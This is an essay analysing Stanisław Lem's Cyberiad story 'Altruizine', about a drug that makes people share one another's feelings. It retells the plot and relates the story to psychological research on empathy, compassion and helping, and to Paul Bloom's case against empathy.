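# Lem's "Altruizine": a tale of a drug that makes people share one another's feelings

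## What happens in Lem's tale?

"Altruizine" is a comic science fiction story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, first published in 1965. It belongs to *The Cyberiad*, his cycle of mock fairy tales about robots. A robot hermit named Bonhomius wants to make living beings happy, so he gives them a drug, Altruizine, that makes all of them within a set distance feel whatever any one of them feels. Within a day of their drinking it, half their city has burned down. In a long, mock-solemn subtitle, Lem presents the story as a true account of the hermit's attempt to make the whole cosmos happy, and of the results.

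Lem (1921–2006) came from Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine. He worked as a car mechanic during the Second World War, studied medicine afterwards, and took a lasting interest in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The *SF Encyclopedia* entry *Lem, Stanisław* counts more than two dozen science fiction titles and translations into at least thirty languages. In the *Cyberiad* stories, robots have kings, knights and gallows as well as spaceships, and human beings hardly appear. The heroes are two robots, Trurl and Klapaucius, whom Lem calls constructors. They are engineers who can build almost anything, and can light or put out a star as easily as other people crack nuts. Usually Trurl builds some unlikely machine, it causes a disaster, and Klapaucius either rescues him or claims to have seen it coming. Rothfork (1977), in *Cybernetics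 and a Humanistic Fiction*, compares them to Laurel and Hardy.

"Altruizine" breaks this pattern, which may be why short summaries disagree about who does what in it. The full text in *Ciberíada* (1965), the Spanish version of Lem's cycle, is clear. Klapaucius builds a machine, and a being that the machine simulates supplies the formula for the drug. Klapaucius then has part of the machine manufacture the powder. Bonhomius carries it to an inhabited planet and gives it out, first on purpose and then by accident. Trurl takes no part in this. He meets Bonhomius afterward, repairs him and listens to him.

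The story first appeared in the collection *Polowanie* ("The Hunt"), according to BookBrainz's entry *Altruizyna, czyli opowieść prawdziwa o tym, jak pustelnik Dobrycy Kosmos uszczęśliwić zapragnął*. The first *Cyberiada* came out the same year, and later editions of that book include the story. *Empatia*, an essay on empathy in science fiction (Łebkowska, 2023), quotes it from a 1972 edition. The story has stayed in print in Poland, where two 2017 books include it: a second volume of *Cyberiada* and the selection *Ogród ciemności i inne opowiadania*.

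Michael Kandel's English version, *The Cyberiad*, was published in 1974. Lem admired it greatly, but Kandel translated freely and reinvented names and puns where a literal translation would have lost the joke. The hermit's Polish name is Dobrycy, from the word for "good", and in Spanish he is Bonifacio. The drug works within fifty yards in Kandel's English, but within five hundred ells, nearly three hundred metres, in the Polish that Łebkowska quotes. Anyone arguing from a detail of the tale therefore needs to know which language it comes from.

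### The hermit and the square planet

On a summer day Trurl is pruning a bush in his garden when a robot limps up the road. String and bits of burnt stovepipe hold the stranger's limbs together, and his head is an old pot full of holes. He uses one hand to hold in the lamps of his open belly and the other to tighten the screws that keep dropping out of him. At Trurl's gate four of his fuses blow at once and he starts to fall apart. Trurl runs out with a screwdriver, pliers and insulating tape and manages to save him. He then settles the robot in the drawing room with a battery and asks how he got into such a state.

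The robot is Bonhomius. He had spent sixty-seven years in the desert in pious meditation, until one morning he asked himself whether all his deep thoughts had ever kept a single rivet from falling out. Perhaps he ought to help his neighbour first and see to his own salvation second. He left the desert, stood dazed in the middle of a busy street, and got into a quarrel with a talking carriage, whose headlamp he hit with his stick. The passenger hushed the carriage and offered him a seat. This was Klapaucius. (Trurl starts at the name, then pretends that it means nothing to him.)

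On the road Klapaucius told Bonhomius about Chlorian Theoreticus, a philosopher whom nobody read and whom Klapaucius had watched die in a fury. Chlorian believed he had proved that one civilisation somewhere must be the most advanced, just as one person in any crowd is taller than the rest. Kandel's English translation calls its level the "Highest Possible Level of Development", or H.P.L.D. Chlorian had never met these beings and did not expect to. Bonhomius concluded that beings so advanced would surely know what to do about an urge to do good.

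Klapaucius had already visited them. He tells this part at an inn, where the travellers stop for the night because the carriage has shouted itself hoarse at pedestrians. Asking for directions would have been useless, since every civilisation thinks it is the most advanced. He found a better method in an old book by another forgotten thinker, which was to search the sky for something that could not possibly exist. He found a cube-shaped star and, beside it, a cubic planet with three initials carved into its metal edging.

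About a hundred inhabitants lay on cushions of diamonds on the sand, among scrap metal, straw and waste paper, scratching themselves. None of them answered Klapaucius's questions. One had little flutes for eyes. Another had taken off his face, laid it in his lap, and was picking its nose. Klapaucius pulled a long string out of a third inhabitant's ear. It had a sweet on it and, at the end, a note inviting him to leave. When he tugged at somebody's arm, it came off in his hand and slapped him.

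So Klapaucius set out to annoy them into talking. All night he howled, turned somersaults and kicked sand in their eyes, until he heard a few of them discussing him in sleepy voices. One suggested changing his character. Another thought that would be rather nasty. A moment later he woke up in his own ship under a mountain of jam jars, marzipan animals and jewellery, about six thousand years' flight from where he had been.

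### How they get the formula

Since the real H.P.L.D. would only throw him out again, Klapaucius decided to build a device that could model anything in the world and have it model an inhabitant of the square planet. He would ask the model about the riddle of the H.P.L.D., and Bonhomius could ask how best to act on his hatred of evil. The device took a year and six days to build. Klapaucius followed plans the dead philosopher had left for a machine of unlimited power, and housed the device inside a hollow moon to save space.

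The first attempt at conversation goes badly. While Klapaucius is out on an errand, Bonhomius, alone at the controls, asks in a trembling voice who is there, and the machine announces itself in Latin as an all-powerful, all-knowing being. Klapaucius comes back and turns its omnipotence down to a billionth. He then orders it to produce a single H.P.L.D. individual and, remembering the silence on the planet, to make that individual talkative.

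Klapaucius demands to know why creatures with the power of gods lie in the sand while their neighbours butcher each other. The being explains at length why its people no longer try to make anyone happy, mostly by listing what happened when they did. Neither visitor accepts this, and they keep shouting about the suffering and about easing it at least a little, until the being yawns. It gives them the formula for an untried remedy, warns them to beware of the results, and says it only wants to be left in peace. On the console lies a sheet describing Altruizine, with a clause disclaiming liability if the results differ from the inventor's expectations.

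Klapaucius then grumbles that the drug works only on living creatures and leaves robots to suffer. Bonhomius reminds him of the bond between all thinking beings. (Readers sometimes credit this line to Trurl, who is not there.) Klapaucius also doubts that it is wise to use the drug on a large scale without testing it. Bonhomius does not share the worry but promises to run an experiment as soon as he arrives.

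Bonhomius wishes to be an anonymous benefactor, so Klapaucius disguises him as a young man with a small moustache and a fringe. He sets off for Geonia, an Earth-like planet four days away, with one suitcase containing his pyjamas and spare cheeks, hair, eyes and tongues, and another containing forty kilograms of Altruizine. According to the sheet on the console, a millimicrogram (a billionth of a gram) is enough for a community of a hundred thousand, so the suitcase holds enough for about four billion billion people.

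### The trial

Bonhomius loosely keeps his promise to Klapaucius. He takes a room at an inn in a small town and, while his luggage is being carried in, drops a handful of powder down the well. He doesn't know that a cow in the stable is about to calve. The maids draw water, the cow bellows, and the vet runs out clutching his belly, followed by the maids and then the innkeeper, all feeling the cow's labour pains. The pain fades at a distance, so they go back in to help several times, and each time it drives them out again. Bonhomius admits to Trurl that he had not thought about animals.

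He concludes that he should have held the experiment in a city, away from farms. He cannot pay his bill because nobody at the inn is fit to speak to him. He cannot take the carriage either, because the coachman and the horses are in labour as well, so he walks. On a footbridge, a suitcase slips from his hand, strikes the edge and bursts open, and all his remaining Altruizine falls into the river that supplies the city's drinking water.

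Łebkowska's summary differs from the text on two points. She sets the trial on Earth, and she has Bonhomius repeatedly spilling the powder by mistake. In the tale he doses the well deliberately and drops the suitcase once. The second difference affects how much blame he deserves. He already planned to drug a city next, so the accident only took away his control over the dose. After watching forty kilograms dissolve, he warns nobody. He walks until nightfall, finds a hotel, watches for the first symptoms and goes to bed.

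Screams wake him. The house across the street is on fire, and a still-warm corpse lies on the hotel doorstep. Six strong men hold down an old man while one of them pulls his teeth one by one, until they find the rotten root that has been hurting everyone in the neighbourhood. Then they walk off, relieved, and leave him there. The fire began in a beer hall. A drunk punched his friend, felt the blow himself, lost his temper and hit harder. The other drinkers felt the beating too and joined the fight with sticks to stop it. Half the hotel's guests followed in their underwear, and somebody knocked over a lamp.

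A few streets away, a crowd has gathered around a house where a couple are spending their wedding night. Soldiers, priests and schoolboys press against the windows and shout at the pair to get on with it, and the bridegroom's great-grandfather is ramming the bedroom door with his wheelchair. Back at the hotel, a cat is hunting mice in the cellar, so guests are leaping from the windows and breaking their legs, and the staff have hidden in wardrobes and under beds.

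By dawn the drug is at full strength, and an itch in one nose makes people sneeze for a mile around. Doctors and nurses run from patients in pain, and only a few pale masochists stay with the patients. Sceptics kick their neighbours to find out whether the rumours are true. After breakfast Bonhomius meets a weeping mob throwing stones at an old woman in black, a shoemaker's widow who buried her husband that morning. Her neighbours could neither console her nor bear her grief, so they are driving her out of town.

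Lem tells the next and bleakest episode at the same brisk pace as the others. A cook in the hotel burns her finger on the soup. A cavalry captain cleaning his gun on the top floor feels the burn, squeezes the trigger and kills his wife and four children. His despair spreads to everyone around him, and one man, out of pure compassion, begins pouring petrol over passers-by and setting them alight to end the agony.

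Bonhomius now looks for even one person whom the drug has made happier. He meets stragglers from the wedding night, who are sneering at the couple's performance and carrying thick sticks to keep away anyone sick or sad. He remembers hearing of a local sage who preaches brotherhood and tolerance, and expects to find him surrounded by disciples. Outside the sage's door he finds some cats, enjoying the good will that comes through the wall and keeps the drooling dogs away. A cripple hurries past, shouting that the rabbit hutch is open. Bonhomius cannot think why that should please the man, and Lem does not explain it.

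Two men then walk up to Bonhomius. One looks him in the eye and slaps the other across the face. Bonhomius is a robot, so he feels nothing and does not flinch, which is how the secret police identify him. He confesses, hoping that his good intentions will count in his favour although half the city has burned down. His captors tap him with pincers to check that they will not feel his pain, and when they feel nothing they all attack him at once. They load what is left of him into a cannon and fire him into space. From there he can see the trouble spreading along the river, among monks, goats, peasants, roosters and songbirds. After a long flight he comes down near Trurl's house.

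### Who is speaking

Bonhomius narrates all of this except the opening scene and a few interruptions by Trurl. His story includes the one Klapaucius told him at the inn and the debate with the H.P.L.D. being, which took place in Latin and which Bonhomius translates for Trurl as best he can. The being is a simulation that Klapaucius has deliberately made talkative. Its claims about happiness are therefore several speakers removed from Lem.

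It is easy to lose track of who is speaking, and good critics have done so. Rothfork writes that Lem puts a point succinctly with "Sometimes men build robots, sometimes robots build men", but in the tale the simulated being says this while brushing off a question from Klapaucius. Rothfork also gives Trurl a passage on how civilisations destroy themselves, which in the Spanish text belongs to Chlorian, the philosopher nobody reads. Lem may well have agreed with both remarks, but the comedy depends partly on a bored know-all making the first and a crank making the second.

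Bonhomius is also an odd witness, because the drug has no effect on robots like him. He is perhaps the only figure in the city who never feels what the others feel. He reports what people do and shout, and has to guess the rest or ask bystanders. The tale never describes first-hand what it is like to share a stranger's toothache or a widow's grief.

Łebkowska calls the *Cyberiad* a cross between a fairy tale and a philosophical tale, full of black humour, and notes that Lem exaggerates on purpose. The form lets him sharpen a dilemma, but it also lets him choose only the cases that make good jokes and leave out any quiet, pleasant moments in the city. Commentators disagree about how much of a lesson he intended. Rothfork reads the *Cyberiad* stories as fables in the old sense, stories that convey a moral. Carlo Frabetti, in his preface to *Ciberíada*, thinks they avoid easy morals in favour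 of irony and fantasy.

Bonhomius is the only character in "Altruizine" who draws a lesson. He does so in his last sentence, and Trurl does not reply. In the Spanish wording, at least, Bonhomius says he has lost all desire to make his neighbours happy by accelerated methods, but he does not say he has given up on helping them.

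## Why does sharing feelings not make people kind?

The sheet describing Altruizine is partly an advertisement, in which the inventor argues that the drug will make people look after one another without making them any less selfish. People look after their own interests, and if they also feel each other's joys and pains, those interests will include their neighbours' happiness. A happy man makes his neighbours happy, so they wish him still more happiness, "in their own interest, and therefore with all their heart", in the Polish text that Łebkowska quotes. When someone suffers, the neighbours hurry to help so that they can stop suffering themselves.

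The inventor also says that the drug works on any creature made of protein but has no effect on robots or plants. It carries sensations and emotions up to five hundred ells, and he guarantees that it carries no thoughts. Those who receive a feeling send it out again, which makes it stronger for the person who had it first. The more neighbours that person has, the stronger it gets. In Kandel's version, walls, fences and hedges give no protection.

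The inventor's argument is more reasonable than it looks. Darwin explained pity in much the same way in *The Descent of Man*. *Why help others?*, a review of research on animals and young children, quotes his view that we relieve another's suffering so as to relieve our own painful feelings at the same time. But the inventor also assumes that people will relieve their own pain by curing the sufferer, and nothing in the drug makes them prefer that. A man who feels another's toothache has a strong reason to stop feeling it. He could do so by curing the tooth, but also by walking five hundred ells away, making the other man walk away, or killing him. He will presumably do whatever is quickest and easiest.

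### The widow and the cow

The shoemaker's widow suffers from a grief that nobody can cure. On the day she buries her husband, her neighbours first try to talk her out of it, as the inventor predicted, but they can't. Because they feel what she feels, they weep as they throw stones to drive her away. Once she is out of range, they no longer feel her grief, and the drug gives them no reason to care about it.

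Every stone that hits the widow should also hurt the people who threw it, but Lem doesn't address this. Perhaps the neighbours are willing to bear some pain to get rid of the grief, or perhaps Lem simply wanted the image of a sobbing mob. The drug also transmits feelings but not thoughts, so the neighbours receive the widow's grief without her memories of the shoemaker or any idea of what she would like them to do.

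The calving cow causes a different kind of failure, in which people's motives are good enough but the drug leaves them unable to act on them. The vet and the people at the inn don't want to be rid of the cow, and they are willing to help her until they get close. A vet can normally deliver a calf partly because he doesn't feel the cow's contractions, but the drug makes him share them.

The drug comes closest to succeeding with the old man who has a rotten tooth. His neighbours remove the cause of his pain, much as the inventor promised, but only to stop the ache they share with him. Once it stops, they have no further interest in him.

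Sharing pleasure doesn't make people kind either. The crowd at the newly-weds' window wishes the couple well only in the sense that it wants them to carry on. Afterwards the crowd carries sticks to use against the sick and the sad. This makes sense if other people's moods are catching, because living next to happy people and keeping the unhappy ones out is easier than cheering up the unhappy.

### How a feeling grows

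The inventor presents the re-sending of feelings as a selling point. A simple model, which is an illustration and not Lem's, gives an idea of what it could do. Imagine *n* people, all within range of one another. One of them has a feeling of strength *s*, and each person passes on a fraction *r* of whatever they feel to each of the others. In the first round the other *n* − 1 people receive *rs* each, or *r*(*n* − 1)*s* between them. They pass this on in turn, some of it back to the person who started it, and so each round is *r*(*n* − 1) times the size of the one before. As long as *r*(*n* − 1) is less than 1, the rounds add up to

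total felt = *s* / (1 − *r*(*n* − 1)).

If *r* is 0.05, each person picks up a twentieth of what each of the others feels. Among 11 people the total is 2*s*, and the person who started it feels only about 5% worse than he would alone. Among 20 people the total is 20*s*. The first person's pain has almost doubled, and each of the other 19 feels nearly as much as the first would have felt alone. With 21 people the total grows without limit, although real nervous systems would presumably fail at some point.

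In this model, everyone who runs over to help makes the pain worse for everyone, including the sufferer. Moving away, or making someone else move away, relieves everybody who stays. Bonhomius chose a city to avoid cows, but a city is about the worst place to try the drug. Re-sending would also explain how an itch can make people sneeze for a mile around when the range is under three hundred metres, since each person who catches it can pass it to somebody further off.

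The same arithmetic applies to joy, so it cannot by itself explain why Lem's city gets worse. Something must also make pain increase more than pleasure, and in the tale it is how people react. Men in the beer hall who feel a beating hit out to stop it and so cause more pain, whereas the crowd's enjoyment of a wedding night does not lead to more weddings.

Lem returned to the idea three years later, this time seriously, at the end of his novel *His Master's Voice* (1968). Its narrator, the scientist Hogarth, is thankful that people cannot really feel what others feel. If even a spark of one person's feelings could pass to another, he thinks, the world would fill with a roar torn out of people's guts. Łebkowska, who quotes the passage, places the altruism of "Altruizine" closer to Nietzsche's warnings about pity than to the theory of Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who coined the word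 "altruism". Nietzsche thought that pity adds to the suffering in the world by spreading it, which is roughly what happens in the model.

### Experiments on helping

Psychologists have tested the inventor's assumption, and the best-known experiments are those of the American psychologist C. Daniel Batson. He distinguishes between two reactions to seeing someone in trouble. One is personal distress, in which a person feels upset or alarmed and wants the feeling to end. The other is a warm concern for the person in trouble, which In-Mind's *Altruism* describes as "feeling for, not feeling as, the other". Batson calls this concern empathy or empathic concern, but since many people use "empathy" for shared feeling, compassion is a safer word for it.

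Batson wanted to know whether anyone ever helps for the other person's sake. His *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) gives the orthodox Western answer by quoting the French writer La Rochefoucauld, who said that even the most disinterested love is a bargain we make out of self-love, expecting to gain from it. The inventor of Altruizine would have agreed with him. Batson's idea was to give people a way to leave. Those who help only to end their own discomfort should leave if it is easy, while those who care about the victim should stay and help.

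Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) describe the first of these experiments, from 1981, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. Students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random while she worked on a task. Elaine was an accomplice on videotape. She seemed to find the shocks very hard to bear and said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew that if they refused they would have to watch eight more rounds, while others knew they could go home. To vary how much the students cared about Elaine, Batson's team had given each one a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, showing values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different.

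Among students who believed that Elaine was unlike them, 64% agreed to take the shocks when they would otherwise have to keep watching, and 18% agreed when they could leave. Among students who believed that she was like them, the figures were 82% and 91%, so being able to leave did not reduce their helping. Each of the four groups had only eleven students, so one person changing her mind would have moved a figure by nine points. But Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments with other victims and other kinds of exit.

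The students in Batson's laboratory who felt little for Elaine resemble Lem's townspeople. They helped when they couldn't get away from her and mostly left when they could. The townspeople can also throw stones at someone who is suffering until that person leaves, which the students couldn't do to Elaine.

A later experiment, from 1983, comes close to the scene in the stable. The experimenters told the students that the shocks they would take over were the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". This time even the students who felt a good deal of compassion helped less when they could easily leave, as the others did. People who feel compassion may still not help if helping hurts enough. Altruizine always makes helping painful, because the helper has to go where the sufferer is.

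Critics of Batson's interpretation object that students who cared about Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her at home. Leaving would then not have ended their discomfort, and helping could still have been selfish. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people believed they could forget the victim. Compassion was linked to helping even when people thought forgetting would be fairly easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Batson's account explains these results better than the wish to escape discomfort does, but it does not consider altruism proven, partly because nobody has ruled out that people help because they fear God is watching.

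In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that people help because they feel at one with the victim. They measured this feeling by asking people to choose from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how readily they would use the word "we". Batson's group objected to the methods and ran two new experiments, in which compassion again made a clear difference.

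Lem also wrote about oneness in "The Trap of Gargantius", another *Cyberiad* story, in which two kings have their soldiers wired together. The more soldiers are connected, the wiser and kinder they become, until the two armies link arms on the battlefield and walk off to pick flowers. Łebkowska warns that this kindness depends entirely on implanted devices, which could stop working at any moment. Still, the result is the opposite of the one in "Altruizine", and the reason may be that altruizine transmits feelings but not thoughts. Soldiers who share one mind have nobody to drive away, whereas people on altruizine remain separate and feel somebody else's pain on top of their own.

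Other research supports the distinction between distress and compassion. *Attachment Insecurity and Altruistic Behavior among Chinese Adolescents* summarises literature that links sympathy with helping, but finds no link or a negative one between personal distress and helping when people can get away from the person upsetting them. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* recounts a Batson study in which listeners who imagined themselves in a needy person's situation felt more personal distress than listeners who imagined how that person felt. Both groups felt more compassion than people who tried to stay objective. Altruizine puts people in the first group's position without their having to imagine it.

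Batson suggested that seeing physical pain tends to cause distress, and that compassion is more likely when the pain is social, as in bereavement. *Subliminal perception of others' physical pain induces personal distress* describes one of his experiments, in which people heard a recording of a young woman who had lost her parents in a car crash. Those who listened from her point of view were more willing to help her. On this evidence, the widow is an odd victim for Lem to have chosen. Real neighbours often bring a widow food. They can do that because they feel sorry for her without being as grief-stricken as she is, and Altruizine removes that difference.

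Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues found clear support for the link between compassion and helping in an online study of 680 people. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated a 1986 study by Batson's group, in which students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could offer to spend time with her. In the original, students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those told to be objective, even when nobody would know what they had decided. In the repeat, which had nearly 280 people, the instructions made no difference to the hours offered, but they had also hardly changed people's feelings. People who reported more compassion did offer more hours, while those who reported more personal distress did not.

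Experiments using games with money have had conflicting results. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, people who had practised taking another player's perspective were no more generous to that player. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people who could see that the other player was suffering gave away more than 70% of their money. So compassionate people do tend to help more, but whether an experimenter can make people helpful by making them compassionate is less certain. Neither finding gives much reason to expect Altruizine to make people kind, because the drug makes them feel one another's pain without making them compassionate.

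### The case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues publicly from this distinction in *Against Empathy* (2014). He uses "empathy" to mean putting oneself in another person's shoes and feeling her pain, which is shared feeling. He recommends compassion instead, so Batson's "empathy" is much closer to what Bloom favours than to what he attacks. Bloom asks the reader to imagine a friend whose child has drowned. One can feel love and concern for the friend, and want to help, without trying to feel the friend's anguish.

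Bloom also draws on work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer with Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk. Ricard lay in a brain scanner and meditated on people in pain. When he meditated with compassion, the feeling was warm and made him want to help. He also tried to share their pain, but soon found it unbearable and felt burned out. When Singer's team trained other people, practice in sharing pain made them feel worse, while practice in compassion made them feel better and act more generously. Ricard is a single, very unusual subject, but the training results are consistent with Batson's.

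Bloom also argues, according to *Empathy Anger and Richness of Life* (2017), that empathy is more biased than compassion guided by reason and can drive people to take excessive revenge on whoever did the harm. In a 2013 piece reproduced by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, he grants that parents should feel empathy for their children and that love requires it, but says that as a guide to policy it often leads to irrational and cruel results. An example of this bias is that people routinely put family and friends ahead of distant strangers, although problems such as global poverty call for more even-handed help (Law, 2026).

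Łebkowska finds the tale closer to Bloom's objections than to the ideas of Kaja Silverman, a theorist who values empathy but distinguishes between kinds of it. Łebkowska points out that Bloom attacks empathy, not altruism. In her reading, other people's emotions and bodily pain take over the drug's victims against their will, without awakening real compassion in them. That fits what Bloom says about distress and burnout, but it fits his complaint about bias less well. He usually worries that empathy leads people to do too much for those close by. The drug's range does draw a sharp line between people who matter and people who don't, but the widow is within that range when people start throwing stones.

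In his 2016 Carnegie Council talk *Against Empathy*, Bloom names three distinguished defenders of empathy. The psychologist Martin Hoffman holds that morality develops from empathy in childhood, and the primatologist Frans de Waal holds that morality evolved from empathy. Simon Baron-Cohen, a psychologist at Cambridge, holds that evil is the erosion of empathy. Lem's city would be a counterexample to Baron-Cohen's view, since its cruelty gets worse as shared feeling reaches full strength. But the city is fictional, and it counts as a counterexample only if empathy means nothing more than shared feeling.

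Much of the dispute is about the word "empathy". Current Affairs' *Empathy Probably a Good Thing* (2017) replies that Bloom is not really against empathy, and blames a book market that rewards surprising titles. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, thinks Bloom treats empathy as a fixed trait when it is better understood as a virtue, which people can have in a better or worse form. He admits that empathy sometimes makes people partial and unfair. Łebkowska objects that Bloom separates emotion from reason too sharply, which makes empathy too easy a target. She adds that scholars no longer assume that feeling with someone means taking on that person's emotions.

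These replies hold for ordinary empathy. A person can decide to imagine how a stranger feels, notice that a friend's story is getting more attention than it deserves, or stop listening for an hour to be useful. But the replies don't apply to Altruizine, because the people who drink it cannot choose whose grief they feel or when to stop feeling it.

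## Why do Lem's most advanced beings refuse to make others happy?

In "Altruizine," Klapaucius tells a simulated member of the H.P.L.D., Lem's most advanced beings, that its people have a duty to end all suffering at once. The being insists that they are kind and says they have already tried to make others happy 64,513 times. It says the hair still stands up on all its heads when it remembers the results, and it recounts a long history of attempts to help that ended in disaster.

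It first divides the ways of making others happy into slow and quick. The slow way is to do nothing and trust every civilisation to manage on its own. The quick way takes people by surprise, either gently or by force. By the H.P.L.D.'s calculations, force causes between one hundred and eight hundred times as much misery as doing nothing, and gentleness, oddly, has the same results.

### What the H.P.L.D. tried

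The H.P.L.D. tried the obvious method, which was to grant wishes. They dropped 800 million wish-granting machines on an unhappy planet, and it blew up before the H.P.L.D. were a light-week away. In the story, the wreckage is the Crab Nebula, which astronomers attribute to a supernova. The H.P.L.D. also built an instrument for reading wishes at a distance, but then they had to decide which wishes to grant. In a religious war, each side may dream of cutting the other's throats. Most civilisations also have secret wishes they would be ashamed to say aloud. A benefactor has to choose between granting these wishes and helping people with what they do out of their remaining decency.

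Artificial pleasures seemed to avoid the problem, since they would hurt nobody else. The H.P.L.D. sent machines that satisfied desires in an artificial reality to two very different peoples. One burned libertines at the stake, partly out of envy, while the other believed in nothing but the body and kept glass boxes full of murders and fires for entertainment. The first people died of pleasure within six weeks and the second within five, loudly praising their happiness. Nine years after Lem's story, the American philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar device famous when he asked whether anyone would plug into a machine that supplied any experience they liked. Nozick thought people would have good reasons to refuse, though Lem's two peoples apparently had no doubts.

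The H.P.L.D. also rained riches on planets, and the inhabitants stopped making any effort. When the H.P.L.D. offered good advice, the people they were advising fired cannons at their flying saucers.

The being's grandfather tried medicine. He straightened the backs of three hundred hunchbacks at once and, being generous, made them beautiful as well. People fried 112 of them in oil because they thought so quick a cure must involve a pact with the devil. Thirty joined various armies and killed one another in battle. Seventeen drank themselves to death for joy, and nearly all the others died of too much love or other vices as they tried to make up for what they had missed. After two years only two were left. One begged to have his hump back, because he had lived comfortably on alms and now had to work, and because he kept hitting his head on door frames. The other was a prince whose deformity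 had kept him from the throne. After the cure, his stepmother poisoned him so that her own son could inherit.

### The case as an argument

The being never sets out its case in order, partly because its visitors keep shouting at it. Its examples do fit together, though, roughly like this:

1. A benefactor can leave a civilisation alone, give its people what they want or lack, or change the people themselves.
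2. Giving people what they want or lack does them harm, either because they want terrible things or because they cannot cope with what they get.
3. Changing people so that they can be happy destroys them and puts somebody else in their place.
4. A benefactor should therefore leave every civilisation alone, to climb at its own pace and owe its good and its evil to itself.

The second step rests on experience. A statistical rule of thumb holds that if something fails in all of *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 3/*n*. For 64,513 trials, that is roughly one in 21,500. But the rule assumes that the trials were alike and that the next one will be like them. The H.P.L.D. tried wish machines, money, advice and surgery, and the failure of one of these is only weak evidence against the others, and even weaker evidence against a method nobody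 has tried.

Many of the disasters also happen because the help is so sudden. The 112 men died because their neighbours had never seen a back straightened overnight. A local surgeon who treated one patient at a time and explained the operation might not have lost any of them. The thirty soldiers died because they were now fit enough to enlist, which people wouldn't usually consider a reason to leave a crooked back untreated. The being concedes part of this when it says that science should replace superstition but needs time to do it. Its evidence suggests that outsiders should not transform other people's lives overnight, but not that nobody can be helped. Bonhomius seems to draw this narrower lesson at the end of the tale, when he uses the being's own distinction between quick and slow to renounce "accelerated methods".

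For the third step, the being describes a planet of believers who live in terror of eternal flames. The young ones imitate their saints and are becoming braver and nobler than their ancestors. They also fight wars over whether Puc ranks above Muc, but the being points out that only some of them die. If the H.P.L.D. removed these beliefs to prepare them for a rational happiness, that would be psychic murder, because the creatures left would no longer be the same people. The German philosopher Bernd Gräfrath, in *Futurologie und Pessimismus*, reads the passage to mean that the benefactor would have replaced the beings he set out to make happy. The H.P.L.D. could instead leave the beliefs in place and prove them false. But about seven million penitents have spent their lives fighting their own natures to save others from the flames, and the being thinks it would be cruel to tell them that it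 was all for nothing.

This objection is more serious than the list of accidents, because better planning would not remove it. Still, the being accepts that the young believers are already becoming unlike their ancestors, and approves. So it cannot think that every change of character is murder. It must mean that the change has to come from the people themselves or happen slowly, but it does not say which.

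The case for leaving people alone has the least support. The being names no civilisation that did well without help. It may have its own in mind, but although its members reached the highest level of development unaided, they now lie among rubbish, scratching themselves. The being also ignores ordinary help. When its visitors ask about ways of easing suffering a little, it yawns. Its examples concern people who tried to make whole populations happy, so they are not evidence against helping someone in a smaller way, such as curing a toothache.

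The being also gives a reason for its people's idleness that has nothing to do with failure. It says that a civilisation that can do everything has nothing left to add, since every path from a summit leads down, and so the most complete omnipotence does nothing at all. The H.P.L.D. could rearrange the galaxies into pretty patterns, but the being asks whether the cosmos would be any better if its stars were triangular or had wheels. Klapaucius could have replied that people suffer from wars and bad teeth, not from the shape of stars, so a powerful being still has something to do, even if it finds the work dull.

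### Why it hands over the formula

After arguing that gifts of this kind always do harm, the being gives its visitors the drug's formula, a more dangerous gift than the earlier ones, to send them on their way. It says that there is no talking to them, and that its people were wiser on the square planet, when they sent Klapaucius away with a heap of presents.

This doesn't fit well with the being's principles. If it believes its own calculations, it should expect the drug to cause far more misery than doing nothing. It may think the harm will be the user's fault, as the disclaimer on the sheet suggests, or it may want quiet more than it wants to prevent harm. The simulation could also be inaccurate, since the real H.P.L.D. gave Klapaucius nothing so dangerous.

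Altruizine also avoids the objections the being has just raised. It grants no wishes, so nobody has to decide which wishes are decent. Because it transmits no thoughts, people keep their beliefs and characters, and the charge of psychic murder does not apply. The townspeople have the same tempers and patience as before, but now they must also deal with one another's pain. Bonhomius still uses the quick way, however, which takes people by surprise.

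### Trurl tries again

Lem published a sequel, "Kobyszczę", in 1971. Michael Kandel's translation, "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness", came out in 1973 in Franz Rottensteiner's anthology *View from Another Shore*. The Polish *Cyberiad* has included the story since 1972, but Kandel's English *Cyberiad* leaves it out, so many English readers know "Altruizine" but not its sequel. A German volume named after the drug contains both stories.

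At the start of *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, a dejected Trurl visits Klapaucius. He complains that they have stopped wars, taught kings to govern and defeated bandits, but that all this help was makeshift and they have never produced Absolute Happiness. Klapaucius replies that such noble projects always end in tragedy and reminds him of the pitiful fate of Bonhomius. He speaks as though he had only watched from a distance, although he built the machine that supplied the formula and had the powder made. In his earlier debate with the being, Klapaucius had shouted that happiness could be given with enough skill and foresight, and Gräfrath thinks the disaster changed his mind.

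It did not convert Klapaucius to the H.P.L.D.'s view, however. He still thinks that a constructor can ease the cares of life, see that justice is done, relight dying suns and "pour oil on the troubled gears of social mechanisms". He denies only that any machine can create happiness. The being had yawned at this limited kind of help, which resembles the politics of Karl Popper, whom Lem admired. Popper wanted governments to remove particular evils one at a time and to leave happiness to private effort. Klapaucius comes closer than anyone else in the two stories to a workable policy, though a reader may feel that he reached it through other people's suffering.

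Trurl calls such reforms crutches and surrogates. For once in his life he wants perfect happiness. He proposes to get round the H.P.L.D.'s argument by building completely new beings whose only function is to be happy, since they would have no earlier wishes to sort through and no earlier selves to murder.

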